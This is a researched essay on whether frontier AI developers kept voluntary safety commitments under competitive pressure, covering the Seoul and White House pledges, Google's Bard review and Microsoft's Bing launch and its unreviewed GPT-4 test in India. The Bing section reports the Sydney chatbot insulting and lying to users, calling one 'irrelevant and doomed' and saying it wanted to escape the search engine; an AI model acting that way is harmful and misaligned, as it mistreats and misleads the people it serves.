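# AI developers' safety commitments under competitive pressure, 2022–2025

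## What the developers promised, and how a promise can be tested

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the most capable level of its time. Between 2022 and 2025, the leading frontier developers publicly promised to review new models before releasing them, reserve computing power for safety research, publish their test results, and stop if a model proved too dangerous to handle. No law enforced these promises when the companies made them, so they are usually called voluntary commitments. Governments still relied on them. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes much of global AI policy as centred on voluntary action by large companies.

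Only a few companies are involved. OpenAI set off the commercial race when it released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. Microsoft has worked with OpenAI since 2019, has invested billions of dollars in it and sells products built on its models. Google merged its two main AI laboratories into Google DeepMind in 2023. Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, makes the Claude models. Meta, the owner of Facebook, makes the Llama models and has let anyone download their weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023.

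The developers compete for users, who may not return once they are paying for a rival's product and used to it. They also compete for researchers, who are scarce and can change employers, and for compute, the computing power (mostly specialised chips) needed to train and run models. While a chip is running a safety experiment, it can't train the next model or serve customers. All of this costs more than the products have earned, so the companies also need investors, who want to back a leader. In *Our principles*, OpenAI's chief executive listed "buying huge amounts of compute while our revenue is relatively small" among the things the company does that look weird (Altman, 2026).

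The developers were aware of all this. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI explained that it capped its shareholders' returns so that it would have less incentive to chase profit and "risk deploying something potentially catastrophically dangerous". But OpenAI also held that it had to be at the cutting edge to have any influence on how AI turned out, and a company that believes this has a reason to keep up with its rivals even when it fears the race.

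### Kinds of commitment

The loosest commitments are general principles. In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI warned of a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI) that would leave no time for safety precautions. It defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to AGI first, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting this project". A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. This is a striking promise, but very hard to enforce, because OpenAI would itself judge whether a rival was value-aligned and how close it was. The principles that Altman published in April 2026 contain no such promise. The closest they come is an expectation that OpenAI will sometimes need to collaborate with governments and "other AGI efforts" on serious safety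 problems before going further.

Other commitments describe an internal procedure. Microsoft (2023), in a paper for the British government's AI Safety Summit, described a Deployment Safety Board it ran jointly with OpenAI, whose processes dated from 2021. The two companies had agreed on capability levels at which a model had to be reviewed before release. Staff documented for the board how they had measured and managed a model's risks, and Microsoft reported that the board had reviewed several models, including GPT-4. A procedure like this is easier to check than a principle, because the board either reviewed a model before release or did not, although normally only insiders know whether it did.

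A pledge of resources can be more exact. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a team to work on controlling AI systems much smarter than people, and promised it "20% of the compute we've secured to date" over four years. The pledge specifies a percentage, the total it applies to and a period. The announcement was also a recruiting advertisement for machine-learning researchers, which may help explain why the company made the pledge.

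The remaining two kinds are promises to governments and if-then safety frameworks. Most of the later disputes turn on their wording.

### The White House and Seoul commitments

In July 2023 seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) agreed to eight commitments with the Biden administration. The full text is in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). Signatories would:

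- have their own staff and outsiders attack their models to find dangerous abilities and failures, a practice called red-teaming;
- share information about risks with governments and each other;
- protect unreleased model weights from theft;
- reward outsiders who report flaws;
- help people recognise AI-generated sound and images;
- publish reports on what new models can and cannot do;
- do research on risks to society;
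- build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change.

The first and sixth promises matter most here. In the first, companies promised to red-team "all major public releases of new models within scope", covering weapons, hacking, tool use and models' ability to copy themselves. In the sixth, they promised public reports, now usually called system cards or model cards, that would include the safety evaluations, except where publishing results on dangerous capabilities would be irresponsible.

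The term "within scope" limited which models required a report. Where the July text mentioned particular models, it covered only those more powerful overall than any then on the market, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. On a literal reading, a company that released a model only as good as GPT-4 did not have to report on it. Eight more companies joined in September (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023), and Wang and colleagues point out that the point of comparison then changed to the signatory's own most advanced model. Apple signed in July 2024. The text set no deadline for publishing a report after a release.

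The commitments also set no penalties. They were to last until regulation covered the same issues, and the White House called them only a first step towards binding obligations. Fortune's *Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI agree to follow AI safety rules* (2023) noted on the day of the announcement that nobody had specified who would audit the technology or hold the companies to account. According to Wang and colleagues, nobody set up monitoring later either. They found public evidence for about half of what the average signatory had promised.

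The Seoul commitments of May 2024 went further on paper. Sixteen companies signed at a summit hosted by Britain and South Korea. The list in the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) includes xAI and China's Zhipu.ai alongside most of the American signatories from 2023. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025. The framework would set thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable unless the company reduced them, and explain what the company would do if a model reached one. The strongest commitment was that, in "the extreme", companies would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds, according to AGORA's unofficial copy of the text, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

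The Seoul commitments again carried no penalty, and each company set its own thresholds, with input from governments "as appropriate". Signatories could change their approach if they told the public and gave reasons. A company that weakened its framework and publicly explained the change would therefore arguably still be keeping its commitments. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher who welcomed the agreement, said in the UK government's announcement that it would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures".

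Some of those measures now exist. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) report in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that a California law, SB-53, allows fines of up to $1 million each time a large developer violates its own framework, though what counts as a violation remains unclear. Developers can also show that they comply with the European Union's AI Act by signing a code of practice that requires a framework. For nearly all of 2022 to 2025, though, a company that broke a promise risked little beyond damage to its reputation.

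### How an if-then commitment works

The thresholds in the Seoul text come from if-then commitments, which a few companies had already adopted. An if-then commitment is a promise that if a model reaches a stated capability, stated safeguards must be in place. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) gives a full worked example. Its author had helped develop the idea and had privately encouraged companies to adopt it.

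In the example, the company first names a capability threshold. The model crosses it if its advice would give someone with a college education but no relevant expertise a substantial chance, say more than 10%, of making and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon with perhaps $50,000 and six months. The company then names the safeguards. Even determined users must reliably fail to get such advice from the model, and terrorists must be highly unlikely to obtain its weights, because anyone who has the weights can remove the safety training. Until both safeguards are ready, the company does not release the model. It should not even store it, which in practice probably means pausing development as the threshold comes near.

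Testers cannot directly check whether a model has crossed the threshold, because that would involve building the weapon. They mostly use easier tests instead, such as questions about biology. If a model does badly on these, it almost certainly cannot do the harder task. If it does well, the company learns much less, and must either run slow laboratory studies with harmless substitutes or assume the model has crossed the threshold and introduce the safeguards early. The Carnegie Endowment therefore recommends a buffer, so that the safeguards become due when tests suggest the threshold is near. Deciding what counts as near is still a judgement, and a rival's launch date can influence it even if the written rule doesn't change.

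Anthropic published the first such framework in September 2023. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* summarises the central promise as a commitment to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever the company's progress outpaced its safety procedures. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) followed in December, with four levels of risk. One rule reads: "Only models with a post-mitigation score of 'medium' or below can be deployed". A model that could help anyone who had taken an introductory biology course to create a biological threat would score "high", and OpenAI could not deploy it until safeguards lowered the score. OpenAI could keep developing the model unless its score after safeguards was "critical". Google DeepMind's 2024 framework was looser because it gave the company a broad alternative to pausing. If a model reached the warning level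 before safeguards were ready, the company would put it on hold "or implement additional protocols".

The obvious objection to such a promise is that if careful companies stop and careless ones do not, the careless ones end up in the lead. The Carnegie Endowment accepts this point and suggests that early voluntary frameworks could include an escape clause, which would let a company stop complying if a competitor that is not complying gets close to building a more capable model. Such a clause makes a promise more honest and probably easier to sign. But it also means that the promise may lapse under the pressure it was supposed to withstand, so outsiders who want to predict what the company will do must also predict what its rivals will do.

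### What to ask of a promise

Companies and their critics often disagree about whether a promise was broken, and much of the disagreement comes from comparing different things. Seven questions help to clarify what is being compared in each case.

1. What were the exact words? Stelling and colleagues found that most frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for weighty steps like pausing development. A company can hardly break a promise to consider something.
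2. Was there a deadline, and a measure by which an outsider could tell success from failure?
3. What would it have cost to keep the promise? A month's delay while a rival launches is a real price. A report that staff have already written costs almost nothing to publish.
4. What shows that competition was the pressure? A launch soon after a rival's is suggestive. An internal message in which a manager gives the rival as the reason is much better. Companies also change course because the science has moved or because a rule turned out to be badly drafted.
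5. What did the company actually do?
6. What does the company say in reply?
7. How good is the evidence? Documents and testimony under oath rank above anonymous recollection, and silence is ambiguous. Wang and colleagues gave a company zero wherever they found no public proof that it had done what it promised, and they acknowledge that it may have done the thing privately.

The answers lead to one of four verdicts. Suppose a company promises outside experts four weeks to test every major new model before release. If the experts get four weeks, the company has kept the promise. If it gives them one week with a model that everybody agrees is major, it has broken the promise. If it gives them one week and explains that the model is only an update of an older one, it has reinterpreted the promise by keeping the wording but narrowing its meaning. If it publishes a new policy that allows two weeks,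 announces and explains the change, and only then releases the model, it has openly revised the promise. None of these verdicts applies if the company has had no major model to release, because the promise has not yet been tested.

Revision is the hardest of the four to judge. The developers expected to change their frameworks. OpenAI called its own a "living document", and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023) publicly committed the company to a framework "that will evolve over time". The science is so young that a company that never revised its rules would be keeping some bad ones. But a company can also revise a rule just before it would start to constrain the company. Stelling and colleagues found frameworks that had grown weaker over time without clear justification, and they argue that outsiders cannot easily tell adaptation from weakening unless the company publishes a log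 of its changes and the reasons for them. Timing is useful evidence. A company deserves more benefit of the doubt if it relaxes a rule a year before any model comes near triggering it than if it does so just before a launch.

Predictive value is a better measure of a promise's usefulness to others than whether the company acted honourably. It is how much a commitment improves a forecast of the company's conduct over a forecast based on its incentives alone. Suppose two people in July 2023 are trying to predict what a developer will do over the next two years. Both know its rivals, its finances and its need for chips, but only one has read its promises. If that person predicts no better than the other, the promises had no predictive value, even if the company kept every one.

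Companies can easily promise what they would have done anyway, which doesn't help outsiders predict their behavior. At the White House, they promised to guard their unreleased weights as core intellectual property and to build AI that helps with society's greatest challenges, both of which a technology company has good commercial reasons to do. OpenAI's pledge of a fifth of its compute was different, because nobody reasoning from incentives alone would have expected a company short of chips to give up so many. A promise can also be a poor guide if the company later revises it, even openly, because anyone who relied on the original wording will have guessed wrong. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies report, perhaps six months after making a commitment, what they have done about it, so that outsiders can judge whether the promise changed what they did.

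## Google's release reviews after ChatGPT, December 2022 to March 2023

In 2018, four years before ChatGPT appeared, Google published seven principles for its AI, including that it should avoid unfair bias and be "built and tested for safety". It did so after employees protested against a Pentagon contract to provide computer vision for drones. Google called the principles "concrete standards" that would govern its products. But it would go ahead only if it believed the likely benefits substantially exceeded the foreseeable risks, and outsiders had no way to check whether it believed this.

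The procedure was somewhat easier to check. Six months later, Google explained that a responsible innovation team first assessed each project, senior experts from across the company advised, and a council of executives decided the hardest cases. By then Google had done more than 100 reviews and had held back a general-purpose facial recognition tool. Google's *2022 AI Principles Progress Update* (2022) names the council as the Advanced Technology Review Council, whose job was to weigh the ethical risks of new applications against business opportunities, "prioritizing social benefit". Google had therefore promised to follow a review process, but not to withhold any particular product.

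### The chatbots Google held back

For several years the reviews held products back. *Towards a Conversational Agent that Can Chat About…Anything* (Adiwardana and Luong, January 2020) introduced Meena, a Google chatbot meant to talk about any subject. Google said it was weighing the risks and benefits of releasing the model and might do so within months, according to The Quint's *Google Has Made a New Chatbot Called Meena*, but it didn't release it. Gaurav Nemade, a product manager who worked on the chatbot until 2020, said Google's leaders refused even a limited release because Meena fell short of the principles on safety and fairness, according to Fox Business' *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*, a Wall Street Journal article from March 2023. A Google spokesman told the newspaper only that the chatbot had been through many reviews and that the company had barred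 wider releases for various reasons.

Meena's successor, LaMDA, met the same resistance. Two of its main developers, Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer, left in late 2021 to found a chatbot company. In August 2022 Google let the public try a limited version of LaMDA through an app called AI Test Kitchen. By the end of that year LaMDA had been through eleven reviews under the principles, and the council had considered it twice. Google reported that the council chose to put testing and guardrails "above speeding the technology to market".

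Zoubin Ghahramani, a vice president of research at Google, publicly defended this policy in November 2022, just before it changed. He told the Associated Press that Google did not want to let people mass-produce AI content without controls "at this stage" because it would be irresponsible for Google to drive that. ChatGPT came out four weeks later (O'Brien, 2023, *Google's scramble to catch up to ChatGPT may be the tech battle*).

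### The code red

OpenAI released ChatGPT free to the public on 30 November 2022, and it had more than a million users within five days. At a staff meeting in December, a Google employee asked whether the company had missed an opportunity by holding back LaMDA. Jeff Dean, Google's head of AI, answered that Google had to move "more conservatively than a small startup" because of the risk to its reputation, according to CNBC reporting cited by Entrepreneur.

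Google's management nevertheless declared a "code red" that same month, Grant and Metz reported in the New York Times, based on a memo and an audio recording. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, redirected many groups to respond to ChatGPT. Google reassigned staff from several departments, including Trust and Safety, to build and release AI products. Trust and Safety's normal work includes protecting users from harm.

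The review council came under pressure too. The New York Times' *Inside the A.I. Arms Race That Changed Silicon Valley Forever* (2023) describes how the company's agenda changed in nine days. Pichai wanted a set of AI products ready immediately, and Kent Walker, Google's top lawyer, had to persuade the council to drop its "customary caution". Jen Gennai, the director of the responsible innovation team, attended the meeting and later described it to her staff in a recording that the New York Times reviewed. In her paraphrase, Walker told the executives, "This is the company priority." He asked for their concerns and added, "Let's get in line." Some of them replied that they would maintain safety standards. Gennai's account is the best evidence of what Walker told the council. It is second-hand, but she had little reason to exaggerate the pressure on her own team.

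Gennai also told the team that it might have to compromise on its standards. Google scored products on several measures of readiness for release, and in a December meeting Gennai said that the fairness score, which concerned bias, might not need to reach 99%, and that "80, 85 percent, or something" might be enough for a launch. Products still had to score 100% on child safety. These details come from Insurance Journal's *Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), a Bloomberg investigation based on internal documents and accounts from 18 current and former workers.

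In January the New York Times reported on an internal Google presentation that set out broader changes. Through a "Green Lane", Google would press the employees who checked products for fairness and ethics to speed up approvals. Product teams would find ways to do some of their own reviews. Google would also "recalibrate" how much risk it accepted when releasing AI technology. The newspaper reported that Google planned to unveil more than 20 new products that year.

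Google's public description of its reviews mentioned none of this. On 11 January 2023, after the code red but before the report on the Green Lane, Croak and Gennai (2023) wrote in *Responsible AI* that strong governance was needed to find and reduce risks "before launching AI-enabled products". They added that minimising those risks was "especially urgent in 2023". Jen Gennai had told her team the month before that a lower fairness score might be acceptable.

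### The Bard review

Google announced Bard, a chatbot built on LaMDA, on 6 February 2023, the day before Microsoft presented its own chatbot in the Bing search engine. Some of the Google employees who tested Bard before its release were alarmed. One reported that it regularly gave instructions for landing a plane that would lead to a crash, and another that its scuba-diving advice could cause serious injury or death. In an internal message viewed by nearly 7,000 people, an employee called Bard "worse than useless" and asked the company not to launch it.

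In March, two members of Gennai's team submitted their risk evaluation of Bard. They thought it was not ready despite its safeguards and recommended blocking its release. According to two people familiar with the process, Gennai then removed the recommendation from the document and played down the severity of the risks. This account appears in *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*, Communications Today's reprint of an April 2023 New York Times article. Bloomberg's investigation also found that Gennai had overruled the evaluation. Google opened Bard to some users on 21 March.

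Gennai disputes much of this. She told the New York Times that because Bard was an experiment, the reviewers were not supposed to weigh in on whether to proceed. She said she had corrected inaccurate assumptions in the document and "actually added more risks and harms". She told Bloomberg that the decision had not been hers alone, and that she had passed the analysis to a group of senior leaders in product, research and business, who approved a limited experimental launch with further training, stronger guardrails and disclaimers. Google said it had made Bard a limited experiment because of these internal debates. Some employees told Bloomberg that the safety checks were sufficient and that Bard was safer than rival chatbots.

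Part of this reply fits the process Google had published. The council consisted of senior product, research and business executives and ruled on urgent cases, so the group Gennai describes was probably the council or a very similar body. Google had also never said that reviewers could veto a product.

The claim that reviewers should not have commented on the launch is harder to reconcile with Google's own account. The progress update says that reviewers "provide launch guidance", which could mean approval, approval with recommendations or a broader rework of the product. That passage makes no exception for experiments. AI Test Kitchen, which let outsiders try experimental uses of LaMDA, had needed several reviews. If reviewers of experiments were not allowed to recommend for or against a launch, that rule was either new or unpublished.

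The two accounts of the edits could both be true, since Gennai may have added risks to the list and also deleted the conclusion. The deletion matters more because executives who had already heard that releasing AI was the company's priority would have received a longer list of risks without the reviewers' judgement that the risks were bad enough to stop the launch.

The evidence for a harsher account of Google's reviews is weak. An anonymous former employee claimed in Fox Business' *Former Google employee* that Google's assessments had shifted their focus from harm to users towards risk to the business. Google replied that the claims were old, came from one former employee, and misrepresented how it launches products.

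### Pressure beyond Google

Meta felt some of the same pressure. In January 2023 one of its employees described internal memos urging the company to speed up its approval of AI products, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Big Tech was moving cautiously on AI. Then came ChatGPT*. Meta had released a chatbot called Blenderbot three months before ChatGPT, but it attracted little interest. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, said it was boring "because it was made safe". Joelle Pineau, who ran Meta's fundamental AI research, responded that the company always looked for efficient reviews but that its priority was "to make the right decisions". The evidence of pressure is much weaker for Meta than for Google, where the chief executive gave the order, because the memos show only that some employees wanted faster approval.

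OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, criticised Google on Twitter when news of the presentation came out. He wrote that "recalibrate" obviously meant "increase", and said that OpenAI would accept less and less risk as its models became more powerful. Almost three years later, in December 2025, Altman declared his own "code red" over the threat from Google's Gemini models (Goldman, 2025, *Sam Altman declares 'Code Red' as Google's Gemini surges*).

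### Whom the earlier caution protected

Google's critics doubt that concern for the public had much to do with its earlier restraint. Timnit Gebru, who had helped lead Google's ethical AI team until a dispute with the company in 2020, argued in January 2023 that Google had been slow because it lacked a strong enough business reason to risk its reputation. On this view, ChatGPT gave Google that reason, and it did not weaken those who warned of harm, because they had never had much power.

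Considerable evidence supports this. Digital advertising brought in more than 80% of Google's revenue, and a chatbot that answers a question directly gives people less reason to click on an ad. Current and former employees told the Wall Street Journal that executives worried public demonstrations of AI could harm Google's reputation and search advertising. Dean's answer at the staff meeting was also about reputation.

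But search revenue can't explain every decision to withhold a system. De Freitas and Shazeer had asked Google to give outside researchers access to their chatbot, which would hardly have reduced its advertising revenue, and executives refused. Google also withheld Imagen, which makes pictures from text, and published specific reasons, including that Imagen tended to show people with lighter skin and to match professions with Western gender stereotypes. Fear of embarrassment or concern about harm might account for both decisions.

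Until November 2022, Google had both public safety and business reasons to wait, so its record could not show which mattered more. After ChatGPT's release, waiting became bad for the business. Google's executives acknowledged that chatbots still invented facts, although the company said it had improved LaMDA's safety and accuracy over the years. Google came close to saying that the market had changed its standard for release when it told the Wall Street Journal that it often reassesses its conditions for releasing products, and that because there was so much excitement, it wanted testers to have Bard even if it wasn't perfect.

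The earlier safety concerns may still have been sincere. Once millions of people were using ChatGPT, one more unreliable chatbot probably added less harm than the first would have done. Under its 2018 principles, Google would consider whether a technology was "unique or more generally available" when judging how people might use it. The progress update also told reviewers to consider the harm of not launching. Neither document contained an escape clause for competitors' actions, of the kind the Carnegie Endowment later suggested. But a rival's launch could have much the same effect, because it changed the balance of benefits and risks that Google had promised to weigh.

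### Whether the promises predicted the release

Within sixteen weeks of ChatGPT's release, Google had arguably reinterpreted its promise rather than broken or openly revised it. It kept the review but, at least for a product it called an experiment, no longer wanted the reviewers to say whether the product should be released. According to employees, leaders had decided in December that the public might forgive a product's faults if Google called it an experiment. It is hard to say that Google broke the promise, because it did review Bard and senior executives made the final decision. Nor did it revise the promise openly, since it announced neither the lower fairness score nor its greater willingness to take risks.

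Anyone predicting in mid-December 2022 whether Google would release a general chatbot by the end of March would probably have said no if they relied on Google's principles, its review structure and its treatment of Meena and LaMDA. A prediction based only on the threat to Google's search business would more likely have been yes, though not with much confidence. Grant and Metz noted that month that Google might be reluctant to replace search with something so poorly suited to advertising. In February, the technology analyst Dexter Thillien still thought ChatGPT was too inaccurate and too expensive to run to seriously threaten Google's search business.

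Google's principles were little help in predicting its release decisions, because the same text could justify holding Meena back and releasing Bard. The published procedure was slightly more useful. Readers could correctly infer from it that there would be a review and that executives would make the final decision, but not how much risk those executives would accept. Even the review was less certain than it appeared, since two employees told Bloomberg that ethics reviews of products were almost entirely voluntary outside the cloud business and a few sensitive areas. If Google had published the scores a product needed before launch, outsiders could at least have seen the required fairness score fall.

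## Microsoft's Bing chatbot and the joint safety board

Microsoft, Google's main rival in the rush to release a chatbot, had also published rules for its AI. In 2022 its Office of Responsible AI released the Responsible AI Standard, a 27-page document explaining how the company would apply its principles to its products, according to Semafor. The Standard requires teams to assess a system's likely impact and requires Microsoft to tell users and customers what the system can and cannot do.

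OpenAI's models also had to go before the joint Deployment Safety Board. Microsoft's wording of the rule covered a model's "first release or downstream deployment", which would include building it into a search engine. Microsoft then reviewed the product itself to check whether its safeguards worked. Difficult questions could go to a Responsible AI Council chaired by Brad Smith, the company's president, and Kevin Scott, its chief technology officer.

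A new OpenAI model was therefore supposed to pass two reviews before anyone used it in Bing. Microsoft wrote this description in 2023, after Bing's chatbot launched. The description is good evidence of the two companies' rule, but nobody outside them could have relied on it in 2022.

### The tests in India

Microsoft began testing a chatbot code-named Sydney in India in late 2020. On 23 November 2022, a user named Deepa Gupta complained about it on Microsoft's support forum. The chatbot "became rude" after Gupta compared it to a robot called Sofia. When Gupta warned that this might be worth reporting, it replied that nobody would listen and added, "You are irrelevant and doomed." *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’* (Mollman, 2023) described the exchange for Fortune. The magazine could not confirm that the exchange was genuine but found it similar to conversations other people had later. Another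 user wrote on the forum that the bot should be removed or completely fixed. A customer service representative seemed not to know what the chatbot was and asked whether this was a Bing issue.

The complaint came a week before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so Microsoft was not responding to ChatGPT's success when it tested Sydney on the public in India.

Microsoft had access to GPT-4 before OpenAI released it and planned to build its new chatbot on the model. According to a Wall Street Journal report summarised by TechYes, OpenAI's staff warned Microsoft against launching too early, because it might take time to reduce the model's inaccurate and strange answers. Microsoft went ahead, and such answers embarrassed it a few weeks after the warning.

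### The launch and the Sydney conversations

Microsoft presented the new Bing on 7 February 2023 and opened it to a limited number of users, while Google was hurrying to release Bard. Smith wrote that researchers, policy experts and engineers had jointly studied the potential harms and built new ways to measure them, and that much of this work was "without precedent". According to Microsoft's later paper, its staff and OpenAI's had red-teamed the model extensively, and a separate team had tested the chatbot in many rounds. The Financial Times' *OpenAI’s red team* (2023) reported that OpenAI had also given outside experts six months to attack GPT-4.

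Within days, users found that the chatbot could insult them, lie, sulk and claim to identify its enemies. In the best-known conversation, it told Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at the New York Times, that its name was Sydney, that it wanted to escape from the search engine, and that it was in love with him.

Microsoft quickly limited conversations to five turns, as Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India* reported, because long ones seemed to confuse the model. The chatbot also began replying that it preferred not to continue when users asked about Sydney or its feelings. Microsoft needed months of further work before it could allow long conversations again.

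Microsoft's executives argued that only public use could have revealed the problem. Scott told Roose that such things "would be impossible to discover in the lab". Yusuf Mehdi, who ran consumer marketing, told Axios that nobody can build the perfect product in a lab and that "you have to get it out and test it with people". *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2024), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, quotes Mehdi's remark as an example of what is wrong with the industry's approach.

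This defence has some merit, and a limited preview with a quick response fits Microsoft's policy of releasing in stages. But Microsoft had already tested the chatbot with users in India, and at least one of them had described the fault in writing eleven weeks before the launch. Mikhail Parakhin, who ran Microsoft's advertising and web services, at first wrote that Sydney had run in several markets for a year without any such complaint. Semafor reported that he later conceded his team seemed to have overlooked some.

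Gary Marcus, an AI researcher and critic of the industry, was harsher when the forum post came to light. He suggested that Microsoft had known in November how the chatbot behaved and had "powered through" anyway, forcing Google to abandon its own caution. The puzzled reply on the forum and Parakhin's retraction fit carelessness better than concealment, but a company that justifies an early release by what it will learn from users still has to read their feedback.

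### The ethics team

In March 2023, about five weeks after the launch, Microsoft laid off its Ethics and Society team, which had helped product managers design AI systems responsibly. The New York Times covered this in the same April 2023 article that described the Bard review. Microsoft had moved most of the team to other groups in October 2022. The few who remained worked with the Bing group as it prepared the chatbot, and after the launch they recorded concerns that users might depend on it too much or mistake it for a person.

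When Microsoft dismissed the team, it kept its rules and the Office of Responsible AI, which had written the Standard. But it lost people whose job was to apply those rules inside a product group while the product was still changing.

The New York Times also obtained an email that Sam Schillace, a Microsoft technology executive, had sent in March. Schillace called it an "absolutely fatal error" to hold back over problems that the company could deal with after a launch. He argued that the first company to bring out a product in a new field wins in the long run, and that its lead may be only a matter of weeks. The email is unusually direct evidence that a senior employee saw a trade-off between caution and beating rivals, and told colleagues to put beating rivals first. But he sent it after Bing's launch, so it cannot explain the launch, and it does not show that his view decided any particular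 release.

### Whether Microsoft used GPT-4 before the board had approved it

The Sydney conversations revealed a failure of testing. In June 2024, a former OpenAI employee separately alleged that Microsoft had skipped the joint safety review.

Daniel Kokotajlo had worked on governance at OpenAI until that April. He told the New York Times that in 2022 Microsoft had quietly tested a version of Bing in India that some OpenAI employees believed contained GPT-4. He had heard that Microsoft did not get the Deployment Safety Board's approval first. In his account, the board found out about the test from reports that Bing was behaving strangely towards users, and then did nothing to stop Microsoft from releasing the chatbot more widely.

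Microsoft's account changed twice. In February 2023 it had said only that the Indian tests used "earlier models". When the New York Times asked about Kokotajlo's claim, Frank Shaw, a Microsoft spokesman, said the tests had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. The NZ Herald reprinted the article with that denial. Shaw then issued a second statement, which Roose (2024) added to the original article. Microsoft now said that "after more research" it had found a "small flight" (a trial of a new feature on some of a product's users) in which some of Bing's results came from a forerunner of GPT-4. Shaw confirmed that the safety board had not reviewed the tests beforehand, and said that the board approved them later.

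Microsoft's withdrawal of its denial settles the central fact about as well as anything short of the documents could. Kokotajlo's information was second-hand, but Microsoft had a strong incentive to stand by the denial. The spokesman's need for more research also suggests that the safety board kept poor records. If the board had approved the tests retrospectively, somebody at Microsoft must have known what they contained, and with good records the company could have answered the question quickly.

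Later accounts mostly concern what OpenAI's leaders did once they knew. OpenAI's nonprofit board of directors, which was separate from the safety board, was supposed to oversee the company. According to a 2025 account of Altman's dismissal, summarised by TBPN Digest (2025), Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman did not tell the directors about the test during a six-hour meeting, and one independent director heard of it only in the hallway afterwards.

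In April 2026 the New Yorker identified the director as Tasha McCauley. As she left the meeting, an employee asked whether she knew about "the breach" in India. Jacob Hilton, then a researcher at OpenAI, told the magazine that the breach "just was kind of completely ignored". The blogger Zvi includes both remarks in *OpenAI #16*, a commentary on the article. Hilton's description matches what Kokotajlo had said two years earlier, although the two are not wholly independent witnesses, since both signed a 2024 open letter calling for more protection for whistle-blowers.

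It is less clear what OpenAI knew in advance. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* states that OpenAI had advised against the Indian test, but also that its leadership did not know about the test at the time. These claims are hard to reconcile unless the advice came from lower down in the company. The first claim may be a confused version of the warning about the February launch. If OpenAI did object to the test, Microsoft overrode its partner as well as the board. It would be a worse fault in the arrangement if OpenAI didn't know, because Microsoft could then test an unreleased OpenAI model on the public without OpenAI noticing.

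### The testimony in Musk v. Altman

The test came up again in May 2026 in a federal court in Oakland, California. Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder, was suing Altman, Brockman and the company, claiming they had abandoned its charitable mission to enrich insiders. OpenAI replied that Musk mainly wanted to damage a competitor of his company xAI, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*.

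Musk's lawyers called Rosie Campbell, who joined OpenAI in 2021 and left in 2024 after it dissolved her team, which studied how to prepare for AGI. She testified that Microsoft had deployed a version of GPT-4 in India before the Deployment Safety Board had evaluated it. She did not think the model had posed a huge risk. According to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*, she objected because OpenAI needed "to set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful" and to have safety processes that people reliably followed.

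Campbell's concessions to the other side made her a more credible witness. Under cross-examination, she agreed that, in her speculative opinion, OpenAI's approach to safety was better than Musk's own company's. She had also signed the employees' letter demanding Altman's return in November 2023. Sarkari Forms' *Sam Altman had a bad day in court* reports that she said she signed because she feared OpenAI's staff would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care even less about safety.

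David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, testified for Musk about how nonprofit organisations should be run. He largely agreed with Campbell, saying that if something needs a safety review, "it needs to happen". His opinion adds little on the facts, because he was answering questions that assumed Musk's version of events. He also estimated that Musk's side had paid him between $300,000 and $375,000, as Piedmont Exedra reported.

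TechCrunch describes the Indian deployment as one of the red flags that led the nonprofit board to dismiss Altman in 2023. In video testimony shown to the jury, McCauley described a broader concern, saying the directors did not have "a high degree of confidence at all" that what they were being told allowed them to make informed decisions.

The Sarkari Forms article on McCauley's evidence probably conflates two incidents. It reports her as saying that Altman wrongly claimed GPT-4 Turbo needed no review before its launch in India. But the Indian test took place in 2022, and OpenAI did not announce GPT-4 Turbo, a faster and cheaper successor to GPT-4, until November 2023.

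### What Altman said about approvals

One of those incidents is the dispute over GPT-4 Turbo. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified that Altman told her the legal department had decided a new model did not need to go to the Deployment Safety Board. Peters, in *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*, reports that she testified this was false. Drawing on the New Yorker's reporting, DIY Haven's *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her* identifies the model as GPT-4 Turbo.

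In the winter of 2022, according to TBPN Digest, Altman told the directors that the joint safety board had approved three controversial enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, asked for the documentation and found that the safety board had approved only one. Toner made a more general charge in a 2024 podcast interview, saying Altman gave the directors "inaccurate information" about safety processes, as Transformer reported at the time.

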